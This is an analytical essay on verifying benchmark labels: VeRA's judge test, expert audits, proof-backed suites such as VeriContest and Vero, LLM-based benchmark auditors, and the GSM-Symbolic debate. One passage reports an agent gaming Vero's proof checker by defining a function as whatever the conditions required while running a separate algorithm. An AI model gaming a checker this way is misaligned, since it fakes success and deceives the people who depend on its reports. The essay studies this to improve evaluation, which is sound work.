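The first two layers catch broken code but not wrong mathematics, since a program that returns 5Rr instead of 6Rr still runs without errors. The third layer would catch that mistake, because 5Rr gives 390 for the source problem, whose published answer is 468.

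But a program can match the one known answer and still be wrong. One that returned 36R would pass, because 36 × 13 is also 468, but for R = 14 and r = 5 it would return 504 instead of 420. Checking a second known answer, such as the one for the triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15, would catch this error. GPT-5 receives the published answer along with the source problem when it writes the specification, so it can, in principle, fit the program to that answer. It also gets up to 20 attempts, with feedback on what went wrong. For Beyond-AIME, 63 of the 100 problems had a specification that passed on the first attempt, and 89 had one by the twentieth.

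The check also relies on the published answer being right. If it is wrong, only a program that reproduces the error can pass.

Hardened problems have no published answers, so Cheng and colleagues use the judge test instead. The judge receives the finished question, the solution to the source problem and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. It does this in five trials, in random order, two with the computed answer and three with wrong answers made by changing it slightly. For the triangle with the label 600, the trials might use 600 twice and 597, 604 and 608 once each. The question passes if the judge is right in at least four of the five trials.

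The wrong answers are included so that a judge that accepts everything fails. It would be right about only two of the five answers, and a judge that rejected everything would be right about three, so neither would pass a question. A judge that flipped a coin for each answer would pass about 19% of the questions.

Cheng and colleagues argue that this allows VeRA to label problems too hard for a model to solve unaided, because judging an answer with the source solution at hand is easier than finding one. That is plausible, but hints can also mislead the judge. It is told that it will see the reasoning of the model that wrote the specification, and is warned that this reasoning may contain mistakes. In the first version, GPT-5 both wrote the specifications and judged the answers, so it could easily repeat as judge the misunderstanding that led it to write a wrong program.

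The choice of wrong answers is another weakness. The published code changes whole-number answers by at most 9 and other answers by at most about 10%, which tests whether the judge notices small numerical errors. The test never compares 600 with 375, the answer that a different reading of the question would give.

Four out of five is also a fairly lenient standard. Suppose a label is wrong, and the judge accepts any wrong answer 10% of the time, independently in each trial. The question then passes about 14% of the time, mostly because a judge that rejects the other three answers needs to accept the bad label in only one of its two trials. Requiring five out of five would reduce this to 0.7%.

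Cheng and colleagues considered the stricter rule of five out of five. Doctoral students in science and engineering checked 50 randomly chosen AIME variants by hand, and the team compared their verdicts with the judge's. With four out of five, the judge wrongly accepted one question and wrongly rejected three. With five out of five, it wrongly accepted none but wrongly rejected 14, so the team chose four to avoid losing so many good questions.

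### What the experts found

The expert audit in the third version tested these checks on a much larger scale.

| | Equivalent questions | Hardened questions |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | 220 | 2,299 |
| Accepted at first | 220 (100%) | 1,733 (75.4%) |
| Accepted after repair | 220 (100%) | 2,187 (95.1%) |

The experts accepted every equivalent question. That does not prove that the programs behind them never make mistakes, but it limits how often they can. If a share p of all questions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors among n independent questions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

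p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 220, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.4%. If the true rate were higher, an audit of this size would find so few errors less than one time in 20.

But questions from the same program are not independent, because a wrong program will probably get several of them wrong. Counting programs is more cautious. The total of 220 matches the first version's contest sets, with 60 questions from AIME 2024, 60 from AIME 2025 and 100 from Beyond-AIME. The sets use 30 specifications for each AIME year and 89 for Beyond-AIME, whose other 11 questions only restate their source problems. With n = 149, the formula gives 2.0%.

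Both limits assume that the experts notice every error. If they missed one in five, the 2.0% would become 2.5%. The limits also describe the average over all programs, so a particular program can be wrong on rare assignments and still pass. If it fails on 5% of assignments, two sampled questions will both be correct about 90% of the time. The limits are needed only for questions drawn later, because the experts read all 220 published questions.

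The hardened questions did much worse. The experts did not at first accept 566 of the 2,299, about one in four. Repairs fixed 454 of these, and the published dataset excludes the other 112.

These questions had apparently all passed the judge test, since their total of 2,299 equals the combined size of the first version's hardened sets, which admitted only questions the judge had accepted. Yet the judge's calibration had found only one false acceptance in 50. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because by the same 5% standard, one error in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

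The two figures measure slightly different things. The calibration figure divides false acceptances by all 50 questions, including those the judge rejected, so it understates the share of accepted questions that were false acceptances. All 50 were AIME variants, while the audit also covered questions built from Beyond-AIME and AMO-Bench, which are harder to judge. An expert may also object to a question whose label is defensible but whose wording is unclear, as with the angle of 60°. Even so, a sample of 50 was too small to validate a pipeline that produced thousands of questions.

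The first version's subtitle included the phrase "Human-Free Verification", and its abstract described reliable labels "without human involvement". For equivalent questions, the claim has held up fairly well, because the experts found no errors that the automatic checks had missed. But people had already written and answered the source problems, and the verification depends largely on those answers. For hardened questions, the claim was wrong. In a set that relied on the automatic checks, one question in four needed repair or removal, and the first version's scores on hardened problems come from such sets.

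For GSM8K, Cheng and colleagues used a less laborious check. They gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the 1,319 original questions and one redrawn version of each, then counted the questions that both models missed. The idea is that grade-school problems should be easy for these models, so if both fail, something may be wrong with the question. The count fell from 28 (2.12%) on the originals to 10 (0.76%) on the redrawn versions.

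The models' shared misses seem to have a common cause. GPT-5 missed 44 of the originals and Gemini 38, and unrelated misses would have overlapped on only one or two questions. But the cause could be either tricky or faulty questions, and plainer wording or easier numbers could also have lowered the count. The first version credits the rewriting with removing ambiguous and mislabeled problems. Yet all 1,319 problems received a specification on the first attempt, and each specification had to reproduce the published label, whether or not that label was correct. The probe can help find questions that may be faulty, but someone still has to read them to check.

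### Recording where each label comes from

Some suites can't compute their labels with a formula. One of them tests tools that look for errors in programs for industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and production lines. A controller repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs, in a short cycle. Engineers often write these programs as ladder diagrams, a graphical language modeled on relay circuits. Each program in the suite comes with a property, such as that two outputs are never on together, and a tool must determine whether the property holds for every possible input.

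Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3*, collected 83 program variants of this kind, 49 of them labeled safe and 34 labeled as violations. They record the basis of every label:

- For 36 variants, the program's design settles the matter, and an expert can confirm it by reading the code.
- For 29 variants, someone has put a documented defect into a safe program.
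- For 18 variants, at least two tools agree, and a person has audited the result.

Dantas and colleagues adopted this rule after nearly mislabeling part of the suite. Two public collections contain controller programs for water tanks, each paired with a malicious copy. The obvious property to test was that the valves never open in a dangerous combination, with the originals labeled "safe" and the copies "violation". When they read the malicious code, they found that the attackers had not touched the valves. Every copy contained a loop that never ends once a sensor reaches a certain value. One loop squares a counter that starts at zero, so the counter never grows. These loops freeze the controller but don't violate the valve property, so the "violation" label would have been wrong.

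A verification tool checking the valve property would therefore have reported every attack as safe, and its answer about that property would have been correct. The property that separates the two groups is that each cycle finishes. As with the triangle's angle, the error was in the question, not the computation, so running more tools on the same property would have produced the same wrong label.

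Agreement between programs is weak evidence when they share a flaw. *X-Coder*, a project that generates programming tasks for training models, sets the expected outputs of its tests by a vote among programs. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that when people audited 150 of the tasks, the voted labels were wrong for 12.7% of them. Of the wrong labels, 94% came from tasks that did not define an input and output format, which led to tests with empty expected outputs. More voting would not have removed these tasks, but a simple filter now does.

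Dantas and colleagues have a similar problem, because their own tool, ESBMC-PLC, helped set some of the labels they then used to evaluate it. ESBMC-PLC matched the recorded label on 43 of the 45 variants it could read and left two undecided. For a more independent check, they translated some of the programs for nuXmv, which uses an unrelated proof method. Its verdicts agreed on all 24 variants that concern outputs locking each other out, and it also proved the two that ESBMC-PLC had left undecided. They made the translations themselves, so a misreading of a program could still affect both tools, although they argue that a faulty translation would usually have changed the verdict.

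Dantas and colleagues count 31 of the 50 benchmarks (a benchmark can include several variants) as validated and mark the other 19 as candidates. Some of the candidates use timers, and tools differ in how they model a standard timer within a cycle, so the same program can be safe in one tool and unsafe in another. For these, they plan to record a separate label for each tool, which seems better than choosing one interpretation and treating every other tool as mistaken.

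### Labels backed by proof

A mathematical proof can cover all of a program's inputs, while tests and audits examine only some of them. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) provides proofs for 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each problem has an ordinary description, a reference solution in the language Rust, and a formal specification, which here means a set of logical conditions on inputs and outputs and is narrower than a VeRA specification. The proof shows that the solution's output meets these conditions for every valid input. The program Verus checks the proof mechanically, with a setting that forbids unproved assumptions.

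The test generators have proofs too. A language model writes a program that produces inputs, together with a proof that every input it can produce is valid. Verus rejects the generator if the proof fails. Requiring such a proof would have prevented the triangle with R = 10 and r = 6 and the out-of-range number in VeRA's example with rows of objects. The reference solution computes the expected outputs, as an answer program does.

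The formal conditions may still not match the description. If they are too strict, a correct solution will violate them. The proof largely rules this out, because it shows that the reference solution satisfies them, and the programming sites' own tests have accepted that solution. But the conditions can also be too loose. For example, correct code satisfies the condition "the output is a list of two numbers", but so does a lot of incorrect code. A proof can't detect this problem, because the reference solution satisfies loose conditions too.

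Xie and colleagues looked for conditions that were too loose by testing them on wrong outputs. They produced an average of about 2,250 wrong outputs per problem by putting bugs into the reference solutions or changing correct outputs directly. A program called Post2Exe turned the formal conditions into code that could accept or reject each output. It worked for 854 of the 1,006 problems, and for 60 of these the conditions accepted a wrong output. In one problem, the task is to find the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or to return −1 twice if the number is absent. The conditions did not require each position to be at least −1, so they accepted the output −9 and −8.

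Human reviewers found the other errors. In one problem, the solver must find how many large and small burgers use up a given supply of tomato and cheese slices exactly, or return an empty list if this is impossible. The original conditions required that a solution exist if the output contained two numbers. They did not require the reverse, so they permitted an empty list even when there was a solution. The reviewers at first disagreed about this case, then replaced "if" with "if and only if".

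Of the specifications, 132 (13.1%) needed correction. Post2Exe found 60 of the errors, and people found the other 72 by reading the specifications. On the 152 problems that Post2Exe could not handle, the two expert reviewers initially agreed in only 86.2% of cases. VeriContest uses a third reviewer to compare the verdicts and a discussion to settle disagreements. A suite with only one reader per question will probably miss some errors.

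The same weakness affects formal mathematics, where *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes missing assumptions and mismatched definitions in statements that models have to prove. Testing statements with specific numbers can help there too. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that such tests flagged 41 statements labeled "correct" in one dataset, and that experts found real defects in all 41. A language model that compared meanings had missed many of the defects that these tests found. VeRA's pipeline could easily add similar tests, for instance by constructing triangles from coordinates and measuring the product of the two sides directly.

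Proofs take far more effort than VeRA's checks, and they limit which problems a suite can contain. Xie and colleagues allowed a coding agent 20 minutes per problem, followed by up to 20 more with an expert's help, and dropped any problem that still had no proof. This removed 354 of the 1,360 problems they attempted, most often because nobody could prove in time that a solution was the best possible one. They had already excluded 2,294 others, mainly because Verus does not support the features or data structures they require. That earlier filter raised the share of easy problems among the LeetCode candidates from 25.8% to 40.2%. The labels in VeriContest therefore have stronger support than VeRA's, but its problems are easier overall than the pool they were selected from.

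## What can an outsider check, and what have such checks found?

An outsider can check a fixed list of questions by solving them and comparing the answers with the labels, but can do little else. A specification suite allows more checks because each published artifact makes a different one possible.

| Published artifact | What an outsider can do with it | A fault this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rules and instance identifiers | Rerun the draw and compare the result with the archived questions | Questions that the published programs did not produce |
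| Template | Compare the wording with what the answer program computes | A phrase with two meanings, or a missing number |
| Generator | Read the code, run it many times, and force extreme values | Values out of range, or some questions far too common |
| Answer program | Feed it extreme inputs, and compare it with a second program | A wrong formula, or a missing validity check |
| Finished questions and labels | Solve a sample without seeing the labels | Unclear wording, or a wrong label |
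| Rejection log | Compare the rejected questions with the accepted ones | A test that has lost its hardest questions |
| Validation and repair records | Repeat the recorded checks, and look for the same mistake elsewhere | A repair to one family that other families also needed |

The most thorough way to check the labels is to write a second answer program. Its writer should work from the question text alone, because someone who has read the first program will probably interpret the question the same way. The outsider can compare the two programs on every assignment if the family is small, but otherwise should choose a sample that includes the smallest and largest value of each slot, cases where two slots are equal, and cases on either side of every validity rule.

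Solving questions by hand is slower but also tests their wording. VeRA's expert auditors did this without seeing the code. By the formula in the previous section, an outsider who solves one question from each of 59 families and finds no error can put the error rate below 5%.

The rejection log can show whether filtering has made a test easier. Suppose a pipeline rejects 44 of 100 candidate questions, about the judge's rate for VeRA's hardened Beyond-AIME questions. If a model would answer 60% of the accepted questions correctly but only 40% of the rejected ones, its published score is 60%, while its score on all 100 would be about 51%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their judge favors easier questions, because it has the most trouble recognizing right answers to the hardest ones. An outsider can investigate this only if the log includes the rejected questions as well as their number. They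 would still have to separate the hard questions from the faulty ones, which may have no right answer.

### A small audit

The family with *a* rows of *b* objects and *c* left over shows why an auditor needs several checks. The generator in VeRA's first version adds 1 to *b* whenever *a* and *b* are equal, which can put *b* out of range and also makes some questions too common. Before the adjustment, *a* and *b* are equal in 19 of the 19 × 19 = 361 equally likely pairs. The adjustment turns (2, 2) into (2, 3), and so on up to (20, 20), which becomes (20, 21). If the third version's generator picks evenly among the permitted values, all 342 pairs of different numbers are equally likely.

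| Pair | Number of such pairs | Chance of each, third version | Chance of each, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* is one more than *a*, both in range | 18 | 1/342 | 2/361 |
| Any other pair of different numbers in range | 324 | 1/342 | 1/361 |
| (20, 21) | 1 | 0 | 1/361 |

An auditor who checked only the labels would find nothing wrong. For a question about 20 rows of 21 objects with 5 left over, the original answer program, a second program and a person working without seeing the label would all get 425.

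Comparing the generator's output with the stated ranges would eventually reveal the fault, but 100 draws have only about a 24% chance of including the pair (20, 21). The auditor would need 250 draws for an even chance and 1,080 for a 95% chance. The auditor can find the fault much faster by replacing the random source with one that returns 20 both times, which makes the first run produce a 21. Trying all 361 picks in turn takes a fraction of a second and also reveals the uneven frequencies.

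Someone who had only the finished questions could also notice the uneven frequencies. In 1,000 questions from a correct generator, *b* is one more than *a* about 53 times and one less about 53 times. With the faulty generator, those counts are about 102 and 50, respectively. But few people would think to count this without having read the code.

The fault hardly affects scores. Even if a model did ten points better on these consecutive pairs than on the others, its total score would rise by only about half a point. But in a problem about two different months of the year, the same adjustment would occasionally produce an invalid month number, 13.

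### Checking a published score

All these checks concern the questions, but a published score also depends on what the model received, what it returned and how a program graded the result. To confirm the score, an outsider needs the exact prompt, the full text of every response, and the settings, such as the model's version, the maximum length of a response and any tools. Anyone who has the responses can grade them again at almost no cost. Without them, the outsider has to run the model again, which costs money, gives somewhat different answers each time, and is impossible once the company retires the model.

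Explaining one of VeRA's results would require reading the model's responses. Cheng and colleagues found that Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the 16 models they tested, scored 15.1% on hardened AIME questions but 45.7% on a set selected to be harder still, while the average over all the models fell from 67.8% to 58.6%. The model may have behaved erratically, but a limit on response length, or a grading program that could not find the final answer, might have had the same effect. Leaving this model out does not change the paper's conclusions.

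Outsiders can't check some other claims even with the responses. Only a model's developer has the training data that would show whether the model had already seen the source problems. Outsiders also can't tell how many draws or prompts a tester tried before reporting one, unless the tester committed to them beforehand.

### How database companies audit results

Companies that sell database software have dealt with these problems for decades, because a good benchmark result helps them win customers. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body founded in 1988, set the precedent with rules that require a company to publish a detailed report with its result and an independent auditor to check the result. The Linked Data Benchmark Council (LDBC) has a similar system for graph databases, which store networks such as friendships or bank transfers.

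LDBC publishes a written specification, a data generator, and a driver, which sends queries to the database and collects the results. *The LDBC Financial Benchmark (version 0.1.0)* (2023) identifies the exact release of its source files. Developers keep changing the main copies of the programs, so LDBC directs users to stable, numbered releases. Two companies that report results for the same version have therefore used the same rules, data generator and driver.

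Each official result comes with a full disclosure report, which must be detailed enough for a third party to reproduce the result. The report describes the database's configuration, the dataset, the driver and the conditions of the run. *The LDBC Social Network Benchmark (version 0.3.3)* (2020) also requires the exact configuration and price of the hardware and software. One company, the test sponsor, submits the result, pays a filing fee and must keep the report correct afterwards. The result carries the sponsor's name, so readers know whom to ask about a mistake.

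The auditing rules cover the whole run, from recording the system's details and loading the data to running the queries. They also include tests of whether the database recovers its data after a failure and keeps simultaneous transactions from interfering with one another. These tests are needed because a database can run faster by skipping such protections, which would make its time misleading. A language model's score can be similarly misleading if the tester allowed it extra attempts, web access or much longer reasoning that its rivals didn't have.

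A specification suite already has counterparts to LDBC's specification and data generator. It usually lacks a common driver, a sponsor who must correct the record, and an independent auditor. The first two would be fairly easy to add. Auditing is harder because many language models run only on their developers' computers, whereas a database auditor can examine the installed software. The auditor of an AI result would need the developer's cooperation, or at least a complete set of responses from a dated version of the model.

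### Language models as auditors

Few AI benchmarks have an independent human auditor, but language models can now do part of the auditing. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, a tool for auditing tasks in which an AI agent writes and runs code. Such a task has four parts: the instruction, a reference solution, a script that grades the agent's work, and an environment of files and software.

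BenchGuard puts all four into one prompt. The auditing model determines what the instruction requires, then traces the reference solution line by line to see whether it does that. Next it checks whether the grading script measures the same thing, whether the instruction leaves out something essential, and whether the environment has the necessary files and software. Finally it merges duplicates, treating two findings as the same if one repair would remove both. Each finding cites the relevant code and has a confidence from 0 to 1, and BenchGuard discards findings below 0.3.

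Tu and colleagues first tried the audit on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. The audit found 12 defects, all of which the creators confirmed. In one task, the instruction names one data file while the reference solution reads another. In another, the agent has to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecules, but the grading script checks for ordinary names such as Foscarnet, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. Individual models found 7 to 10 of the 12 defects. But the list of 12 came from the audit, so we can't tell from these figures how many defects all the models missed.

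A second, fairer test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of these exactly, and five models together identified 20. Auditing all 50 tasks with the five models took under 12 minutes and cost $14.38.

False alarms are the main drawback. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including duplicates. Of these, 111 matched an expert revision at least partly and 272 matched none. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 by hand, which took less than an hour, and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real errors. Those 24 covered only five distinct problems, because several models had reported the same ones. The other 248, about two-thirds of all findings, were mostly complaints about defensible scientific choices, information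 that the environment already supplied, or grading details with no demonstrated effect on scores.

The five problems were still worth finding. In one task, the grading code removes a minus sign from the answer. In another, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models reported this problem, which the experts had not reported. Tu and colleagues attribute such oversights to people's difficulty in noticing their own assumptions. Someone who knows why the samples should be dropped may not realize that a reader couldn't guess it.

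*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 168 benchmarks. Its system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses one agent to download a benchmark and organize its files, and a second to examine each task by opening files and running commands. To rate how serious a problem is, the second agent considers how five hypothetical experienced developers would handle the instruction. The problem is minor if they could work out what the grader requires with some effort, and major if even their expertise would not be enough.

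The audit found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, and only minor ones in another 15.1%. It flagged major issues in 137 of the 500 Humanity's Last Exam questions it examined. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they judged about 41 (73%) to be right, 10 partly right and 5 wrong. If only 73% of the tasks flagged for major issues really had them, the overall figure would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. This estimate is rough because the 56 findings came from just 12 well-known benchmarks and many flagged tasks have more than one finding.

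Auto Benchmark Audit also misses defects. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 issues, and the audit found 14 of them exactly and 3 partly. On the BIXBench revisions, it found 15 of the 24 issues, while BenchGuard found 13 using the same model. On ScienceAgentBench, each found 10 of the 12 defects. Letting the auditor explore the files was therefore little better than using a single prompt, at least on these two small sets.

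Records of agents' attempts helped more. Wang and colleagues ran one audit without these records and a second with them. On average, the first flagged only 53% of the major issues that the second found. For example, an auditor can more easily spot a test that rejects correct solutions after seeing it reject one. Published responses would therefore help outsiders find faulty questions as well as check scores. However, the records need to be fairly complete. In the BenchGuard experiments, adding agents' full programs increased the number of ScienceAgentBench defects that Claude Opus 4.6 found from 10 to 11 of 12, but adding short summaries on BIXBench reduced the number of issues it found from 13 to 8 of 24.

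One benchmark in the large audit, Reasoning Gym, generates its questions with programs. The auditor found major issues in 6 of the 200 questions it examined (3%), compared with 13.2% for mathematics benchmarks overall. This does not show that generated questions are safer, since the audit also found no major issues in 60 AIME problems and only 6 in 500 problems from MathArena, a collection based on mathematics contests. A faulty generated question is also more worrying than a faulty contest problem, because its program may have produced many others with the same fault.

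### Proving that a benchmark is wrong

Someone still has to review every finding from a language model, but a finding with a mathematical proof needs much less checking because a computer can verify the proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) builds this option into a benchmark of 43 software projects in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. The projects' functions must satisfy 2,705 logical conditions in total. The agent normally has to prove that every condition holds, either for a reference implementation or for code it writes itself.

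If the agent thinks the benchmark is at fault, it can submit one of three other proofs:

- that the reference implementation violates at least one of the conditions;
- that no possible implementation could satisfy a particular condition;
- that several conditions contradict one another, although each can be satisfied alone.

The second and third apply when the agent writes its own code, since an error in the reference implementation is then irrelevant.

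Ye and colleagues used this method while building the benchmark and found 38 faulty conditions in 9 of the 43 projects, along with 6 groups of conflicting conditions. They repaired all of them before the reported tests. Sixteen of the 38 faulty conditions came from a single project, so the 38 are not independent discoveries. Most of the 38 were mistakes in translating definitions from another language (18 cases) or missing restrictions on the inputs (17).

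One conflict concerned Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary text that uses the equals sign as padding. One condition required a function to accept the equals sign, but another required it to reject every character with a code between those of "9" (57) and "A" (65). The equals sign has code 61, so no function could satisfy both. The human reviewers had missed this, but an agent proved the contradiction in essentially one line. The repaired condition makes an exception for the equals sign.

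Other errors involved strings of bits. Three conditions required the result of combining two strings to have the same length as the first. The reference code stops at the end of the shorter string, so these conditions fail whenever the second string is shorter. Requiring the two strings to have equal lengths fixed this. Four more conditions failed for strings so long that the number of ones no longer fits in a 64-bit number. A second auditing agent found that the first attempt to repair these four was also wrong. Ye and colleagues then proved that all seven repaired conditions hold for the reference code, which is stronger evidence than failing to find another counterexample.

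Two auditing agents searched for faults. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 known faults and OpenAI's Codex found 30, including 25 that both found. This overlap gives a rough estimate of how many faults both agents missed. If they had searched independently and every fault had been equally easy to find, the expected total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which would leave about two undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because faults that are hard for one agent to find tend to be hard for the other.

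The tested agents together left 219 of the 2,705 conditions unproved, even though the best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects. Ye and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, and they are probably right in most cases. But no one can tell whether a given condition is hard or impossible to prove until someone proves or disproves it.

As with VeriContest's proofs, a condition that is too loose or otherwise wrong can go unnoticed as long as some code satisfies it, so Ye and colleagues still rely on people to review what the conditions mean.

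A suite like VeRA could accept similar challenges without formal proofs. An outsider would submit values that the answer program accepts and explain why the resulting question is invalid or its label wrong. For the triangle problem without its validity check, they could submit R = 10 and r = 6 and point out that 10 is less than twice 6. The makers could verify such a report in seconds and then search for the same omission in other specifications.

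### Do more parts mean more errors?

These audits lend some support to a general objection to executable benchmarks, which is that they have more parts that can disagree. A fixed question has two parts that must agree, the text and the label. An agent task has an instruction, a reference solution, a grading script and an environment, so six pairs of parts could disagree. A VeRA specification has a similar number, because its slot schema, template, generator and answer program must all describe the same problem. In the example with rows of objects, the generator did not keep to the stated range. In the hardened triangle problem, the template allowed an interpretation that the answer program did not.

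Agents may also exploit weaknesses in the checker itself. While developing Vero, Ye and colleagues had an agent write a function for the shortest path through a network. For the proof, the agent defined the function as whatever value the conditions required, which made the proof trivial. It then attached an ordinary path-finding algorithm for the computer to run. The results matched the reference code on 20,440 test networks, so comparing outputs would not have exposed the trick. Stricter conditions would not have helped, because the definition would have satisfied those too. Ye and colleagues had to change the grader to reject this construction.

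The wider evidence is less clear. Wang and colleagues argue that complicated environments and grading lead to more defects, and mathematics benchmarks, which need neither, did have the lowest rate of major issues. But coding benchmarks had the second lowest rate, at 14.1%, although they depend heavily on software and tests, while medical benchmarks, which depend on software much less, had a rate of 41.5%. How carefully people built and reviewed the benchmarks may matter more than how many parts the benchmarks have.

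Most of the confirmed errors were also in the instructions, which a fixed list has too. Instructions accounted for 7 of the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench and 21 of the 24 issues in BIXBench. These counts are somewhat inflated because BenchGuard's rules require the auditor to attribute a defect to the instructions whenever the reference solution could equally be at fault. Even so, missing information in the text was by far the most common problem. Publishing code helps because readers can see which assumption the makers forgot to state. With a fixed list, a reader whose answer differs from the label may never learn why.

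The extra parts therefore create more chances for error, but they also make errors easier to find if someone checks the parts against each other. The objection is strongest for agent tasks, where the environment can change after publication and a grading script may reject good work for reasons nobody foresaw. It is weaker for mathematical families such as VeRA's, whose programs are short and need little besides Python. Their makers can automate many of the checks before release, for example by making each generator produce its extreme values and testing every resulting assignment against the slot schema.

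## What happens to scores when familiar problems are redrawn?

Researchers can test whether a model's scores depend on familiarity with particular questions by redrawing them. They keep each problem's computation, change its numbers, names or wording, and compare scores on the original and redrawn versions. Memorizing the answer to one version doesn't help with the others, so a drop in scores may mean that the original scores partly reflected familiarity. The drop may also come from harder numbers, unclear wording or chance, and most of the disagreement about redrawn tests concerns these other explanations.

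### Large drops in the first tests

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) turned 2,060 of the 5,000 test questions in MATH, a set of contest problems, into programs. One problem is to find the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are randomly arranged. The answer is 5/7, and for any word of n letters with exactly two E's it is (n − 2)/n. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three redrawn versions.

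Srivastava and colleagues drew three new versions of each problem and gave credit only if a model solved the original and all three. By this standard, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 25.98% to 10.82%. They call the relative drop in accuracy the reasoning gap. GPT-4's gap of 58.35% was the smallest among the models they tested, and the largest was 80.31%.

This measure exaggerates the effect of familiarity, because a model has to be right once for the first figure and four times for the second. A model that has never seen the originals and solves every version 80% of the time would get all four right only 41% of the time, for a reasoning gap of 49%. Random slips probably don't explain the whole gap, though. Srivastava and colleagues found that it was already close to its final size with one new version, whereas the 80% model's gap would then be only 20%. The measure also ignores problems that a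 model fails in the original form but solves in a new one, so the gap can never be negative.

Some of the new questions were also much harder than the originals. One original asks for the probability that two spinners with one-digit numbers give a product that is a two-digit even number. The published generator can put five-digit numbers on the spinners and ask about eight-digit products. It can also add several numbers to the first spinner, although the template always says that this spinner has four sections. GPT-4 gave no solution to any of the three new versions, which Srivastava and colleagues took as a sign that its correct answer to the original was spurious. The new versions may instead have been too laborious or self-contradictory.

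Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used easier problems and a simpler comparison in *GSM-Symbolic*. They wrote templates for 100 GSM8K questions, drew 50 instances from each, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Google's Gemma2-9b-it scored 87.0% on the 100 originals and 79.1% on the new questions, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. The strongest models changed less. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%, and o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

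### Objections to GSM-Symbolic

Statisticians soon examined the results, which many readers took as proof that language models can't reason. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova and colleagues tested each model's change in score separately. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. When they combined results from seven models less closely related to each other, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

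Two of the four significant changes may come from mistakes in the table of results. The table lists the same score on the redrawn problems, 25.6 ± 3.25, for the base model Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned counterpart, although their original scores are 50.0% and 33.0%. Llama3-8b, the model that seemed to improve, also has the same redrawn result as its counterpart. If someone copied the wrong rows, Gemma-7b's drop and Llama3-8b's gain are not real.

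The variation between sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues also treated as surprising, was no larger than chance would produce. Gemma2-9b's best and worst results on the 50 sets of 100 questions were more than 12 points apart, but the standard deviation of its results was only 3.0 points. A model with a 79% chance of answering each question correctly would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points between such sets. Ivanova and colleagues also found that chance could account for the variation.

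Their other objection is that the new questions contain larger numbers. The example template in the GSM-Symbolic paper is based on a question about 62 toys, but it generates totals between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original question. VeRA's check at the base assignment is meant to catch this fault. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two models would get all the additions and subtractions in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with smaller numbers and 82.1% with the published ranges. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9, though it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

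Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that modern models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. They checked the individual calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's responses and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Over four calculations, however, those rates give a 4.3% chance of at least one mistake on GSM8K and a 6.6% chance on GSM-Symbolic. The difference could account for 2.3 of the 7.9 points the model lost, which leaves most of the drop unexplained.

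They also reject the statistical assumptions, though they accept that their results are not significant under them. In their view, anyone who truly understands a grade-school question will answer all its versions correctly, so there should be almost no random variation. That reasonably describes an ideal reasoner, but real models and people make careless mistakes, so a mistake in one version of a question does not show that the model has memorized another.

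The most careful reanalysis is by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Scores changed significantly for eight of the 20. If redrawing had no effect, about one such change would be expected by chance, so the effect is probably real for some models. They also confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. After they allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

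Długosz and colleagues then changed the prompts for those eight models. Some prompts asked for a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. Microsoft's phi-2 no longer did worse on the new questions with these prompts, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B no longer did worse with any of the alternative prompts, and large numbers did not affect them much, so learned patterns more plausibly explain their earlier results. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

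### Newer models on grade-school questions

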